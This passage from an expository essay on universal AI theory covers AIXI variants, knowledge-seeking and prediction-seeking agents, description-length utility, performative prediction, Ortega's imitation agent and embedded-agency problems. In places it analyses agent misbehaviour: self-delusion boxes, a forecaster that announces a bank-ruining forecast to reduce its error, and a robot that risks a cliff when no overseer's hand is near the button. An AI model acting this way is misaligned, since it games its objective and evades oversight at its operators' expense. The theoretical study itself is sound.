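Ring and Orseau also define a prediction-seeking agent, whose utility is 1 when it guesses its next observation correctly and 0 otherwise. An agent in Hutter's prediction game had the same aim, but its guesses could not affect the sequence. Ring and Orseau's agent can act on the world it predicts, so it can make that world easier to predict.

The delusion box is ideal for an agent that values correct predictions. The number of errors a predictor makes is at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe its environment. If the world takes 1,000 bits to describe and "there is a box that does what I tell it" takes 50, the agent avoids many errors by programming the box to show a simple pattern and ignoring the rest of the world. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing lasting from the box, because the box only returns what the agent's own program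 specifies. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau gives the reason that knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked". Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment and expect the learning agent to behave similarly.

These values conflict directly in the two-door example. Suppose an agent knows that the left door shows picture A with probability 0.9 and the right door shows it with probability 0.2. A prediction-seeking agent goes left, because it can be right 90 per cent of the time there by guessing A, but only 80 per cent of the time at the right door by guessing B. An entropy-seeking agent goes right, because the entropy is 0.72 bits there and 0.47 bits at the left door. An information-seeking agent has no preference, because it has nothing to learn at either door.

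All three agents use the same probabilities. A designer had to decide whether surprise is good, bad or useful only when it teaches the agent something, and no amount of data about the doors would settle that. Ring and Orseau give a reason to prefer knowledge-seeking: of the agents they compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended when it can control its inputs. That gives a designer a reason to choose this value, but the value doesn't follow from the predictions.

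### Log-probability as a utility

Log-probabilities turn any distribution into a preference, and John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, shows that one can go the other way too. For any utility function $u$ on a finite set of outcomes, the distribution

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha u(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\alpha u(x')}}$$

has logarithms that rank all gambles exactly as $u$ does, where $\alpha$ is any positive number. An efficient code for $P$ spends $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits on outcome $x$, with short codes for probable outcomes. Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as making the world cheap to describe in a code that was designed for the world one wants.

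Suppose picture A is worth $\ln 9$ (about 2.2) more than picture B. With $\alpha = 1$, the preferred distribution gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, so describing an A takes 0.15 bits and describing a B takes 3.32. For the left door, the expected description length is $0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 3.32 = 0.47$ bits. For the right door it is $0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.8 \times 3.32 = 2.69$ bits, so the agent goes left.

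Wentworth splits this quantity into two parts: the entropy of the distribution over outcomes, and that distribution's divergence from the preferred one. The table also includes a third door, which always shows A.

| Door | Chance of A | Entropy | Divergence | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.72 | 1.97 | 2.69 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The left door matches the preferred distribution perfectly, but the agent would still choose the third door. So "making the world look like a model" describes utility maximisation accurately only when entropy is the same for every option. Wentworth points out that enlarging the description of the world can always make it the same. If the description includes the pictures behind all the doors, opened or not, the agent's choice no longer affects the total entropy.

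The preferred distribution is not a belief. With $\alpha = 2$ it would give A a probability of 0.988 instead of 0.9, but the agent would make all the same choices. If two weather forecasters gave those probabilities, data could show which of them was right. In the discussion of the post, Mennen notes that Wentworth's construction does not refer to the distribution the agent uses for its beliefs. Another commenter, localdeity, doubts that the equivalence is very informative. Suppose a world takes 100 bits to describe and someone dislikes a random quarter of its possible states. Reaching a state they like shortens the description only from 100 bits to 99.58, however strong the dislike is.

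Active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses a similar device. It holds that agents reduce the mismatch between their expectations and their observations by revising the expectations and by acting to bring about what they expect. The theory represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution over observations. An agent that wants to see A gives it a high probability, such as 0.9, and so chooses the left door under the scores above. The usual formulation also gives a plan credit for the information it would provide about the hidden state of the world, so it combines a preference for expected observations with a kind of knowledge-seeking.

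An obvious objection is that someone has to set the 0.9 by hand. If we use the induced model instead, the agent prefers whatever it has learned to expect, so it keeps whichever habit it already has. An agent that has always used the left door expects A with probability 0.9 and stays there. An agent that has always used the right door expects A with probability 0.2. Under its model, the expected surprisal is 0.72 bits for the right door and 2.12 bits for the left, so it stays at the right door.

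If prediction were all that mattered, staying in a dark room where nothing happens would be an even better choice. In a review of Wentworth's post, Leon Lang asks why people don't do this if they supposedly only predict the world. He suggests that they might first predict a desirable world and then change the world to match, but he isn't sure he believes this.

Defenders of active inference similarly reply that an animal's expectations come from its body and evolutionary history as well as its experience. A person expects to be warm and fed, so a dark room without food soon becomes surprising. On this view, natural selection supplied the preferred distribution, so a designer doesn't have to specify it.

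This is a reasonable account of where an animal's preferences come from, but it requires some expectations to stay fixed despite contrary evidence. After a thousand hungry days, a universal inductor would predict another hungry day, and hunger would no longer surprise it. To continue looking for food, the agent must keep the preferred distribution fixed while the rest of its model learns. The distribution therefore acts as a utility function, and it came from evolution rather than induction.

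### Missing probability as death

A value might also come from the probability lost when programs stop printing. AIXI's value formula treats this lost probability in a particular way, but nobody chose that treatment as a preference.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If no percept arrives, the policy has no new history to respond to, so the agent takes no further actions. They prove that a policy's value doesn't change if the missing probability is instead assigned to a permanent death state with reward 0. The value formula adds up rewards only over percepts that arrive, so it assigns death a value of exactly zero.

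This makes the agent's choices depend on whether a constant is added to every reward, which should not matter. Suppose a path gives a reward of 0.6 at every step, and jumping off a cliff beside it brings no further percepts. On the scale where a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, the path is worth 0.6 and jumping is worth 0, so the agent stays on the path. If every reward is lowered by 1, the path is worth $-0.4$ and jumping is still worth 0, so the agent jumps.

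With ordinary probabilities, subtracting a constant from all rewards lowers every value by the same amount and changes no decision. Here the value of death doesn't change, because death isn't a percept and has no reward to subtract from. If the designer adds an explicit death percept with reward 0, the subtraction lowers that reward to $-1$ as well, and the agent stays on the path. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if no reward is negative and some other action has a positive value, and seeks certain death if all rewards are negative. They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, since the agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, but they concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

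AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death, and the estimate falls as it survives. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that make the same predictions about percepts, except that under one of them it dies with probability 0.1 at every step. Each step it survives multiplies the relative weight of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9. After 44 steps the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of safety, even if the dangerous hypothesis is true. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the dangerous hypothesis, and the agent never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that along the sequence of actions AIXI actually takes, its estimated chance of death goes to zero. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, is deadly.

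Leike and Hutter found that missing probability can also keep a knowledge-seeking agent from seeking knowledge, even in deterministic environments, if its probabilities aren't rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose that, under every hypothesis, an action produces one particular picture with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. This action reveals nothing about which hypothesis is true, but the picture alone contributes $0.5 \times \log_2 2 = 0.5$ bits to the entropy-seeking value. Another action would reveal which of two hypotheses, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, is true. That action is worth only 0.29 bits, so the agent prefers the first.

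### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. A program that stops printing may just be a hypothesis that has run out of predictions. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, they therefore suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance. After the string 01, the earlier toy machine gave 4/7 to a 0 and 2/7 to a 1, with 1/7 missing. If the missing 1/7 is ignorance, the probability of a 0 can be anything from 4/7 to 5/7.

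The model then describes a set of probability distributions, and the agent needs a rule for choosing when their expected utilities differ. Wyeth and Hutter examine the cautious rule, which takes the lowest expected utility in the set. They compute it with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works for probabilities that don't add up to 1. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst that can follow a missing percept is zero reward forever. The usual formula gives death the same value, so the two interpretations give the same result for AIXI's standard rewards.

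They disagree when the lowest possible reward isn't 0. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ counts with weight $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth

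$$2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots\right) = \tfrac23$$

so action 1 is better. If ending means ignorance, the worst continuation still has a reward of 1 at every step, because no lower reward exists. Always taking action 2 then guarantees the 1 that action 1 would give plus an expected bonus of 1/3, for a total of 4/3, and action 2 is better.

The cautious rule also removes the odd effect of shifting the rewards, since subtracting 1 from every reward also lowers the worst case by 1. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and future rewards lose a tenth of their weight with each step of delay. A safe action gives 0.6 at every step. A risky action gives 0.9 whenever a percept arrives, but 0.1 of the probability is missing at each step. The table gives the value of always taking the risky action. The agent compares this with the value of always taking the safe action, which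 is 0.6 before the subtraction and $-0.4$ after it.

| What the missing probability means | Value before | Value after | Choice before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth zero | 0.43 | −0.05 | Safe, then risky |
| Ignorance, assume the worst | 0.43 | −0.57 | Safe both times |
| Ignorance, assume the best | 0.95 | −0.05 | Risky both times |
| Nothing, rescale to sum to 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | Risky both times |

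Every row has the same percepts, with the same probabilities and rewards. So even with explicit rewards, the predictive model does not fully determine the value function, and someone has to decide what value to assign to a silent program.

Computability gives some support to the cautious rule. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can approximate the rule's values from below whenever it can do so for the utility function and the probabilities, provided that the utility is continuous and never negative. This generally fails if death is worth zero and some rewards are negative. But they write that ignorance by itself doesn't justify pessimism, and that a philosophically justified way of rescaling the probabilities might work better.

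## Taking away the maximisation: observers and agents that only predict

The agents in the previous section differed in what they scored, but each took the action with the highest score. If we remove that step and keep only the universal model of one's own future, induction alone might determine what happens to the observer, leaving it nothing to choose. Alternatively, the observer might only publish forecasts, or it might act by predicting its own next action and then taking that action.

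### Induction as a law of nature

Physics normally starts with a world and works out what an observer in it will see. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, starts with the observer and assumes no world at all. At each moment the observer is in some state $x$, a finite string of bits that contains its memories and current observations. The next state adds one bit $b$ to the end of $x$, and the universal distribution fixes the chance of each bit:

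$$P_U(b \mid x) = \frac{M_U(xb)}{M_U(x0)+M_U(x1)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine. These are the rescaled predictions from the first section, so on the toy machine an observer in state 01 would see a 0 next with chance 2/3.

A Solomonoff inductor would treat these probabilities as beliefs about an unknown source. In Müller's theory they are objective chances, like the chance that a photon passes through a half-silvered mirror, and there is no source behind them. They apply even to observers that could never calculate them. His example is an insect at the edge of a table, which may have a high chance of experiencing a fall next even though it has no beliefs about falling.

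Müller, a physicist in Vienna, wants an answer to "What will I see next?" in cases where the physical facts seem to give none. Suppose a company scans a dying patient's brain, destroying it in the process, and then runs a copy in a simulated world. The patient wants to know whether he will wake up there. Nobody else can find out by experiment, because the simulated person will say he did whether or not it is true.

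The postulate doesn't include a world, so Müller has to explain why we seem to live in one. He proves that for every computable distribution $\mu$, the observer's chances converge to those of $\mu$ with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Roughly, this is because drawing a sequence from a mixture is the same as picking one hypothesis by its weight and then drawing the sequence from that hypothesis. The pick is $\mu$ with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and Solomonoff's theorem then guarantees convergence. An observer therefore shouldn't be surprised to find simple laws, since the guaranteed probability for laws that take 100 bits to describe is 1,024 times as large as for laws that take 110.

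*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) identifies the apparent external world with the computation that generates $\mu$. This computation starts in a simple state, follows short rules, and contains many things besides the observer's own bits. An observer can use the computation to explain what happens, for instance that a foot hurts because a brick fell on it. Müller regards the computation as a convenient fiction, because the chances of what happens next depend only on the observer's state.

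When Alice observes Bob, the laws of her world give the chances of what his brain will record next, while the postulate gives the chances of what Bob himself will see. Müller proves that the two converge as Bob's state accumulates data, but they can differ when someone interferes. Suppose the operator of a simulated world puts a giant pink rabbit next to the house of Charlie, an inhabitant. The computer now shows a startled Charlie. But the postulate takes only Charlie's state into account, and induction from that state predicts an ordinary day, so she will probably experience one.

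A known defect of the theory is that its observers never forget anything, because each state contains all the earlier ones. Müller is working on a replacement. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) describes the approach as an active research programme, not a settled solution.

### Whether Müller's observer can choose

The postulate contains no actions. The next state includes whatever the observer remembers having done, so a single law gives the chances of both its choices and its observations, and nothing is left for the observer to decide. Someone facing the two doors from the earlier sections might have a 0.72 chance of soon being in a state with a memory of going left and a view of picture A, which is the 0.8 chance of going left times the 0.9 chance of then seeing A. Any goals the observer has are regularities in its state and tend to persist for the same reason other regularities do.

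Müller treats intervention as a higher-level notion that makes sense within an apparent world, and doesn't conclude that choice is an illusion. He refers to philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who hold that free will is compatible with lawlike behaviour. This position is coherent, but it has a strange consequence for a patient deciding whether to pay. The chance of waking up in the simulation depends only on the patient's state, so it is the same even if the company takes the money and never runs the program, as long as the fraud leaves no trace in that state before the scan. Paying can change that chance only through what it adds to the patient's state, such as the memory of having paid.

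Even with a definite chance, the patient would still have to weigh a simulated life against the price. The chance may not be definite, because, as Müller acknowledges, the choice of $U$ can give a particular next bit almost any probability between 0 and 1. He only counts a claim as a prediction if it holds for every $U$. That is enough for theorems about the long run, but calculating the expected value of a single decision requires actual numbers.

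The theory doesn't need maximisation because it describes what will happen to an observer, including what the observer will choose. If the observer pursues goals, the law predicts that it will keep pursuing them. The law doesn't replace the reasoning the observer uses to pursue those goals.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system that only publishes forecasts also seems to have nothing to choose. But Solomonoff's theorem assumes that some program can compute the source's probabilities, and this assumption may fail once people respond to the forecasts.

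Suppose depositors read a forecast of the probability that their bank will survive the year. If the forecast is below one half, they withdraw their money and the bank survives with probability 0.1. Otherwise they leave their money in, and it survives with probability 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are therefore both correct. Both also have an expected squared error of 0.09, so we can't choose between them on accuracy.

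If the same thing happens every year with a new bank, a learner will usually settle on one of the two forecasts, and its starting point strongly affects which. For example, Laplace's rule forecasts $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ survivals in $n$ years. This forecast is at least one half when there are at least as many survivals as failures, so we can follow the number of survivals minus the number of failures. This difference starts at zero and tends to move further from it. From zero, it rises and never returns to zero with probability 0.8, and it falls and never returns with probability 0.089. Otherwise it returns to zero and the same odds apply again. The forecasts therefore settle near 0.9 with probability $0.8/0.889 = 0.9$, and near 0.1 with probability 0.1. If the first forecast had been 0.49 instead of 0.5, these two probabilities would have been swapped.

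The choice of universal machine determines a universal inductor's first forecasts, so it presumably has a similar effect. Solomonoff's theorem gives no guarantee here, because the source now depends on the incomputable $M$.

Neither of these learners prefers one outcome to the other, but a predictor that chooses its forecast to minimise its expected error can. Suppose the bank survives with probability 0.8, instead of 0.9, when its depositors stay. A forecast of 0.8 is still correct, but its expected squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1. The predictor will therefore announce 0.1, which will probably ruin the bank.

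People who discussed oracle AI, meaning a system that only answers questions, worried early on that a predictor might model itself as part of the world it predicts and make its own forecasts come true. One reply is that an inductor outputs $M(xb)/M(x)$ without comparing the effects of outputting different numbers, so it doesn't choose its predictions to reduce its errors. This is better than replying that Solomonoff induction is incomputable and so can't contain a model of itself, because that reply doesn't cover the computable approximations someone might build.

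Machine learning researchers study such cases as performative prediction. They call a forecast stable if it is the best one for the outcomes it causes, and optimal if no other forecast has a smaller expected error when each is judged on the outcomes it causes. In the last example, 0.1 and 0.8 are both stable, but only 0.1 is optimal. Sometimes no forecast is stable. Suppose a low forecast leads the government to rescue the bank, so that the bank survives with probability 0.9 if the forecast is below 0.5 and with probability 0.1 otherwise. No forecast then matches the probability that results from it. A forecast of 0.5 has the smallest expected squared error, although the bank then survives with probability 0.1.

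Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent preferred worlds that are easy to predict. An error-minimising forecaster has the same preference, and its forecasts are its actions. So if a designer tells a predictor to minimise its error, and people respond to its forecasts, the designer has given it a utility function. Leaving out the instruction avoids this, but then something else, such as the prior or an accident in the early data, has to select among the correct forecasts.

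### Acting by predicting one's own actions

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) lets the predictor act but gives it no objective. The hypotheses are programs that write whole histories, so a program $p$ gives probabilities for both the agent's next action, $\nu_p(a \mid h)$, and the next percept, $\nu_p(e \mid h,a)$. AIXI's hypotheses give only the percept probabilities. Each program has a prior weight $w(p)$, normally larger for shorter programs, and the weighted mixture is a joint distribution over actions and percepts.

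Two rules turn this mixture into an agent. Under the first, only percepts change the weights:

$$w(p \mid h_{t+1}) \;\propto\; w(p)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(e_k \mid h_k, a_k)$$

The programs' probabilities for the actions don't appear in the product, because Ortega treats the agent's own actions as interventions. The second rule says how to act. The agent samples its next action from the mixture's prediction:

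$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_p w(p \mid h)\,\nu_p(a \mid h)$$

This amounts to picking a program at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and doing what that program would do. Neither formula contains a maximum or a reward.

### Actions as evidence or as interventions

This example shows what the first rule prevents. An agent starts with weight 0.5 on each of two hypotheses. Under one, it goes left with probability 0.9 and the left door gives a reward of 1. Under the other, it goes left with probability 0.1 and the left door gives a reward of 0. The agent then goes left.

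If the action counts as evidence, the first hypothesis now has probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

If the action is an intervention, the probability stays at 0.5 until the payment arrives.

Suppose the payments arrive only at the end of the week. An agent that counts its actions as evidence goes left the first time with probability 0.5. If it does, it goes left again with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. After two moves to the left it is 98.8 per cent sure that the left door pays, and after three, 99.9 per cent, although it has learned nothing about the door. If it had gone right three times instead, it would be just as sure that the left door pays nothing.

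In this example, Ortega's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with the correct probabilities. The agent sampled its first action from the mixture, so it had a probability of 0.5 of going left whether or not the left door pays. The two hypotheses assign that action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which are both wrong for this agent but could be right for someone who knows the building. If the agent watches such a person go left, it should conclude that the left door pays with probability 0.9. Ortega's agent would do so, because it treats another person's action as an observation.

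The distinction also affects the value that a joint model predicts. Suppose the right door pays 0.5 under both hypotheses. The average payment is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$ under the first hypothesis and $0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ under the second. Averaging these gives 0.70, which is the correct expectation for someone who knows the building. Ortega's agent can expect only 0.50 on its first move, because its choice does not depend on which door is better. An agent that took its value directly from the joint mixture would overestimate it by 0.20.

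If a designer who knew which door leads to the reward had given the agent its tendency to go left, the agent could learn something about the doors by noticing that tendency. Treating its actions as interventions would then be wrong, because it would ignore this evidence. Hutter's alternative to AIXI, the joint universal distribution, does count actions as evidence.

### How the world can demonstrate actions

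An agent that excludes its own actions from the evidence never learns which of two programs to follow if they agree about every percept but predict different actions, because no experience changes their relative weights.

The Bayesian control rule, an earlier method that Ortega developed with Daniel Braun, uses the same two formulas. Its users typically avoid the problem by pairing each model of the environment with the policy that best achieves a chosen objective in that environment. The agent then learns how to act as it learns about the world, but its policies again depend on an objective.

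Ortega's new solution is to let the world demonstrate the actions. For example, a teacher might write problems on a board and toss a coin after each one. On heads, she writes the answer, and the pupil can learn from it. On tails, the pupil has to write the answer. We can compare the pupil's answer with the one the teacher would have written, even though nobody sees hers.

Ortega proves a bound on how far the agent, here the pupil, can depart from these unseen answers. He assumes the following:

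- The coin's bias may depend on what the pupil has seen, but given that, the toss is independent of the answer the teacher would write.
- The pupil can't tell in advance who will write the next answer.
- Whoever starts an answer finishes it.
- The pupil gets infinitely many turns.
- One of the programs in the mixture gives exactly the world's probabilities, and these always add up to 1.

Let $D_t$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's distribution and the pupil's at the pupil's $t$-th answer. It is the average, over the answers the teacher might give, of the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the pupil's. If $w$ is the prior weight of the correct program and $r$ is an upper limit on the odds that the pupil has to answer, then

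$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}[D_t] \;\le\; r\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

For a fair coin, $r = 1$, and a correct program of 100 bits gives a bound of about 69. If each problem has one definite answer, the expected number of wrong answers over an infinite run is at most about 69. If the pupil has to answer nine times out of ten, $r = 9$ and the bound rises to about 624.

The proof first uses the loss bound for mixtures from the first section to show that the mixture's total loss on everything the world writes exceeds the correct program's by at most $\ln(1/w)$. This bound covers the answers the teacher shows, because the world writes those too. The result then extends to the answers she doesn't show, because the pupil's distribution before each coin toss is the same whichever way the coin lands.

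This bound is consistent with Hutter's heaven and hell example, where the agent loses all its later rewards after one wrong action, because Ortega's theorem counts that action as one wrong answer. Ortega says that his results guarantee neither high reward nor safety.

The 100 bits also have to describe everything the world writes, including the choice of problems. If that description takes a billion bits, the bound for a fair coin is 690 million wrong answers.

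The second assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose the pupil can see who will write next. One program gives the right answers throughout, while another gives them only when the teacher writes and gives 0 when the pupil does. Both predict everything the pupil observes equally well. If the second program is ten bits longer, it keeps about a thousandth of the first one's weight, so the pupil will follow it about once in a thousand turns, forever. Ortega thinks his account fits large language models unusually well, since they produce behaviour by continuing text. But a dialogue usually shows whose turn it is, and then the proof doesn't apply.

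### Whose goals the imitator pursues

Ortega's theorem covers any answers that a program can generate, so the teacher can demonstrate reward maximisation. Each problem on the board could describe a small world with its rewards and a last time step, and the answer would be a plan with the highest expected reward. If each problem has one definite answer, the agent makes only finitely many mistakes even though new problems keep arriving, so it has to learn a method rather than memorise answers. The teacher could also demonstrate obedience to a list of rules, or different ways of choosing for different kinds of problem.

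In this sense, reward maximisation is one of many behaviours the agent can learn. It could learn to minimise reward in the same way, as AIXI's twin does. The theorem doesn't show that it could learn to be AIXI, because no program computes AIXI's actions.

If the agent's percepts include payments, its model implies an expected future payment, as any model of such a stream does. The agent has a value function in that sense, but it doesn't use it to choose actions. Suppose it has learned that the left door pays 1 and the right door pays 0.5. Its surviving hypothesis still gives going right a probability of 0.1, so it earns an average of 0.95 per step where a maximiser would earn 1. Even before it knows what the left door pays, it tries that door only because its hypotheses give the action some probability, not in order to find out.

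If an agent has instead learned from a purposeful teacher, then by the earlier argument from economy, a short program for the teacher's answers may well contain the teacher's goal and a procedure for pursuing it. Ortega similarly notes that a hypothesis can include, as subroutines, a utility function and a rule for choosing with it. When the agent samples such a program and acts on its output, it runs the search for the best action. Because it copies the policy as a whole, it needn't know how to divide the program into a planner and a reward, as it would if it were inferring the teacher's goals from behaviour.

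The two formulas contain no values, so the agent seems to inherit them from its teacher. It acquires whatever goals the demonstrations express, along with the teacher's mistakes. If the world would have filled the gaps with random digits, the agent learns to write random digits. AIXI's designer has to specify which part of the percept is the reward, and the choice of teacher plays a similar role for Ortega's agent.

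What the agent inherits from its teacher is least secure once the teacher leaves. If the agent writes every answer, the odds $r$ are infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. The agent's behaviour then depends on which programs its earlier observations favoured and, where they favoured none, on the programs' lengths. Suppose the agent learned by watching the thermostat from the second section, where the program with the reflex was three bits shorter than the one with the goal. If the heater breaks after the agent takes over, the agent will follow the reflex with probability 8/9 and keep switching on the broken heater.

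## The objection that AIXI leaves itself out, and the direct repair

Ortega's agent predicts its own next action, but AIXI's hypotheses only take actions as inputs. When AIXI plans, it assumes that at each later step it will receive the percept, compute the best action correctly and take it. A real agent runs on a machine that the world can damage, reprogram or switch off. The objection is that none of AIXI's hypotheses treats the machine that computes its actions as part of the world.

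A universal model of one's own observations has to account for one's actions. So if the objection is right, such a model doesn't lead to AIXI unless someone repairs AIXI first.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and her actions are among the facts about it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. They consider AIXI a good theory of such agents, but say it treats the environment "as if it were made with a slot which the agent fits into".

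### The anvil

The best-known example is a robot that runs AIXI and drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen. Rob Bensinger discusses it in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue in which he argues for his own views and those of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky against Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

The robot in this example may drop the anvil even though it does not want to die. Suppose its ordinary life has a value of 0.6, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. The robot believes that the anvil will end all reward with probability $d$, bring a reward of 1 at every step with probability $b$, and otherwise change nothing. Dropping the anvil then changes its expected value by $0.4b - 0.6d$, so it drops the anvil if $b$ is more than 1.5 times $d$. A sensible person's $d$ is close to 1. Bensinger claims that AIXI's $d$ may be so small that even a very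 small $b$ is enough for it to drop the anvil.

One of his reasons is that predicting death makes a hypothesis longer. A program that reproduces the robot's history and then stops needs an instruction to stop, which isn't needed to reproduce the history itself. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the program that stops starts with about a millionth of the weight of a program that carries on as before. Bensinger compares this to having a series of odd accidents while making toast, which would lead few people to conclude that the universe will end the next time they try.

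He also argues that AIXI can't learn about its own death from the deaths of others. A person who has seen other people die, or behave strangely after a blow to the head, expects the same to happen to them. AIXI can model other brains as well as a person can, but it doesn't count itself among them. A fixed rule identifies its experiences with a program's output, and no evidence can change that rule, so AIXI never considers which physical process its experiences might belong to.

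Xia suggests that the engineers train the robot by lowering its reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil or walks towards a cliff. Bensinger replies that the robot would then learn only the dangers its trainers recognise, and they may miss some. A few small punishments also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. And the robot would notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, so it might try the cliff when nobody is there.

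The argument from length seems too strong. AIXI's mixture already contains programs that stop printing, and Martin and colleagues interpreted this stopping as death. More importantly, the best program for predicting a robot's percepts may simulate the laboratory and read each picture off the simulated camera. Once the anvil has flattened that camera, the simulation produces a black picture without any extra instruction, and the program would need extra lines to keep showing the laboratory.

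One of three AIXI specialists who commented anonymously on Bensinger's argument made a similar point. The specialist wrote that, for the agent, receiving no more observations is not really different from receiving "black" forever with the lowest reward, which AIXI can expect. An AIXI that knows nothing about anvils may still drop one on itself, but so may any other learner, including a human.

This handles damage to the camera, the reward signal and the motors. Damage to the process that chooses the actions is harder to handle. However detailed the simulation is, it takes the next action as an input. It can predict how a pulse of heat will move through the robot's processor and which memory cells will change, but not that the robot will choose differently as a result. So AIXI could know every fact about the memory and still expect to plan just as well after someone wipes it.

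### The Heating Up game

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game called Heating Up, in which an agent faces a box containing ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, for a reward of 1. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, for a reward of 10. To carry out X, the agent must reverse a hash, a function that is easy to compute but very hard to undo. A thermometer in the box detects the heat of this computation, and if the agent gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes and the reward is 0 whatever the agent does.

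Soares says no environment of Hutter's kind can represent this game. In Hutter's framework, the probability of each percept depends only on the actions and percepts so far. Suppose two agents both output X, but one found the answer on a slip of paper while the other computed for hours. The first should get 10 and the second 0, but a program that receives only the symbol X can't distinguish them.

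Adding a thermometer reading to the percepts would let the agent learn what makes it hot, which could help an agent that is able to think less. AIXI is not able to, because it evaluates every plan up to the last time step before it takes any action, so choosing P takes as much computation as choosing X. The same is true of AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. It has no action that reduces its computation, and it needs roughly $t \times 2^l$ steps per action. For $l = 1000$, that is more than $10^{300}$ times as long as any program it considers can run.

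Soares describes a similar problem for induction alone. An inductor that considers only programs running for at most $t$ steps between observations itself takes more than $t$ steps. A universe that contains this inductor must also take more than $t$ steps, so the inductor gives probability zero to every universe it could be in.

The Heating Up game combines two difficulties: thinking has physical side effects, and it uses computing resources. AIXI ignores the second by design, since it is an ideal with unlimited computing power. The game is therefore a better objection to using AIXI as a blueprint for real machines than to AIXI as an ideal. Damage to the agent's choices is a problem for the ideal too, because someone could stick an electrode into even a machine with unlimited computing power.

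### Learning from corrupted actions

Hutter doubts that the anvil will be a problem in practice, according to Wyeth, who has discussed it with him at length. An agent can watch itself through its own camera. When it writes on paper, it sees the words and the hand holding the pen. It may find no pattern in its own action bits, but it will find patterns in the camera images of their effects, which it can use to build a model of its body, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores the action bits. Hutter also points out that people long believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine.

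Those people also had pain and an inborn fear of heights to protect them, whatever they believed about the soul. Hutter makes an exception for the part that produces the actions, but the objection is about that part.

The specialist also had an answer for this part. Suppose that after step 718, something in the machinery turns the left-arm signal into the right-arm signal. AIXI will believe that it chose the left arm, but it will see the right arm move. An environment that swaps the two arms after step 718 is computable, so AIXI's mixture has contained it from the start.

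This answer works if the history contains the action that AIXI chose. If an electrode changes the action before the agent records it, the history contains "right arm", the camera shows the right arm moving, and the agent sees no mismatch. Wyeth compares the usual version of AIXI to someone who takes over the controller from a friend who has been playing badly. The friend's poor moves give the new player no evidence about the rules of the game.

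He proposes a variant that ignores its record of past actions. It uses the percepts to recalculate what AIXI would have chosen at each earlier step, then learns from the history with those choices filled in. If AIXI would have chosen the left arm but the camera showed the right arm, the variant has to look for an explanation in the environment.

For example, suppose a lamp is lit whenever the electrode is on. Under one hypothesis, the arms do what the agent chose, apart from random slips with probability 0.01. Under a second, they do the opposite whenever the lamp is lit. The second hypothesis has a program ten bits longer, so the initial odds are about 1,000 to 1 against it. Engineers switch on the electrode while the agent is choosing the left arm, and the right arm moves. In the variant's history, this event has probability 0.01 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so the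 odds shift by a factor of 100. After three such trials, they are nearly 1,000 to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis. In the ordinary record, each trial appears to show an arm moving as the agent chose, which counts against the second hypothesis.

If small currents in the processor change what the robot does, then by the same physics an anvil that crushes the processor will probably change it permanently. Wyeth expects that after enough harmless tampering, and enough data about the outside world, his variant would strongly prefer not to run the anvil experiment. The variant would still not believe that its choices depend on its processor, only that the world interferes with them.

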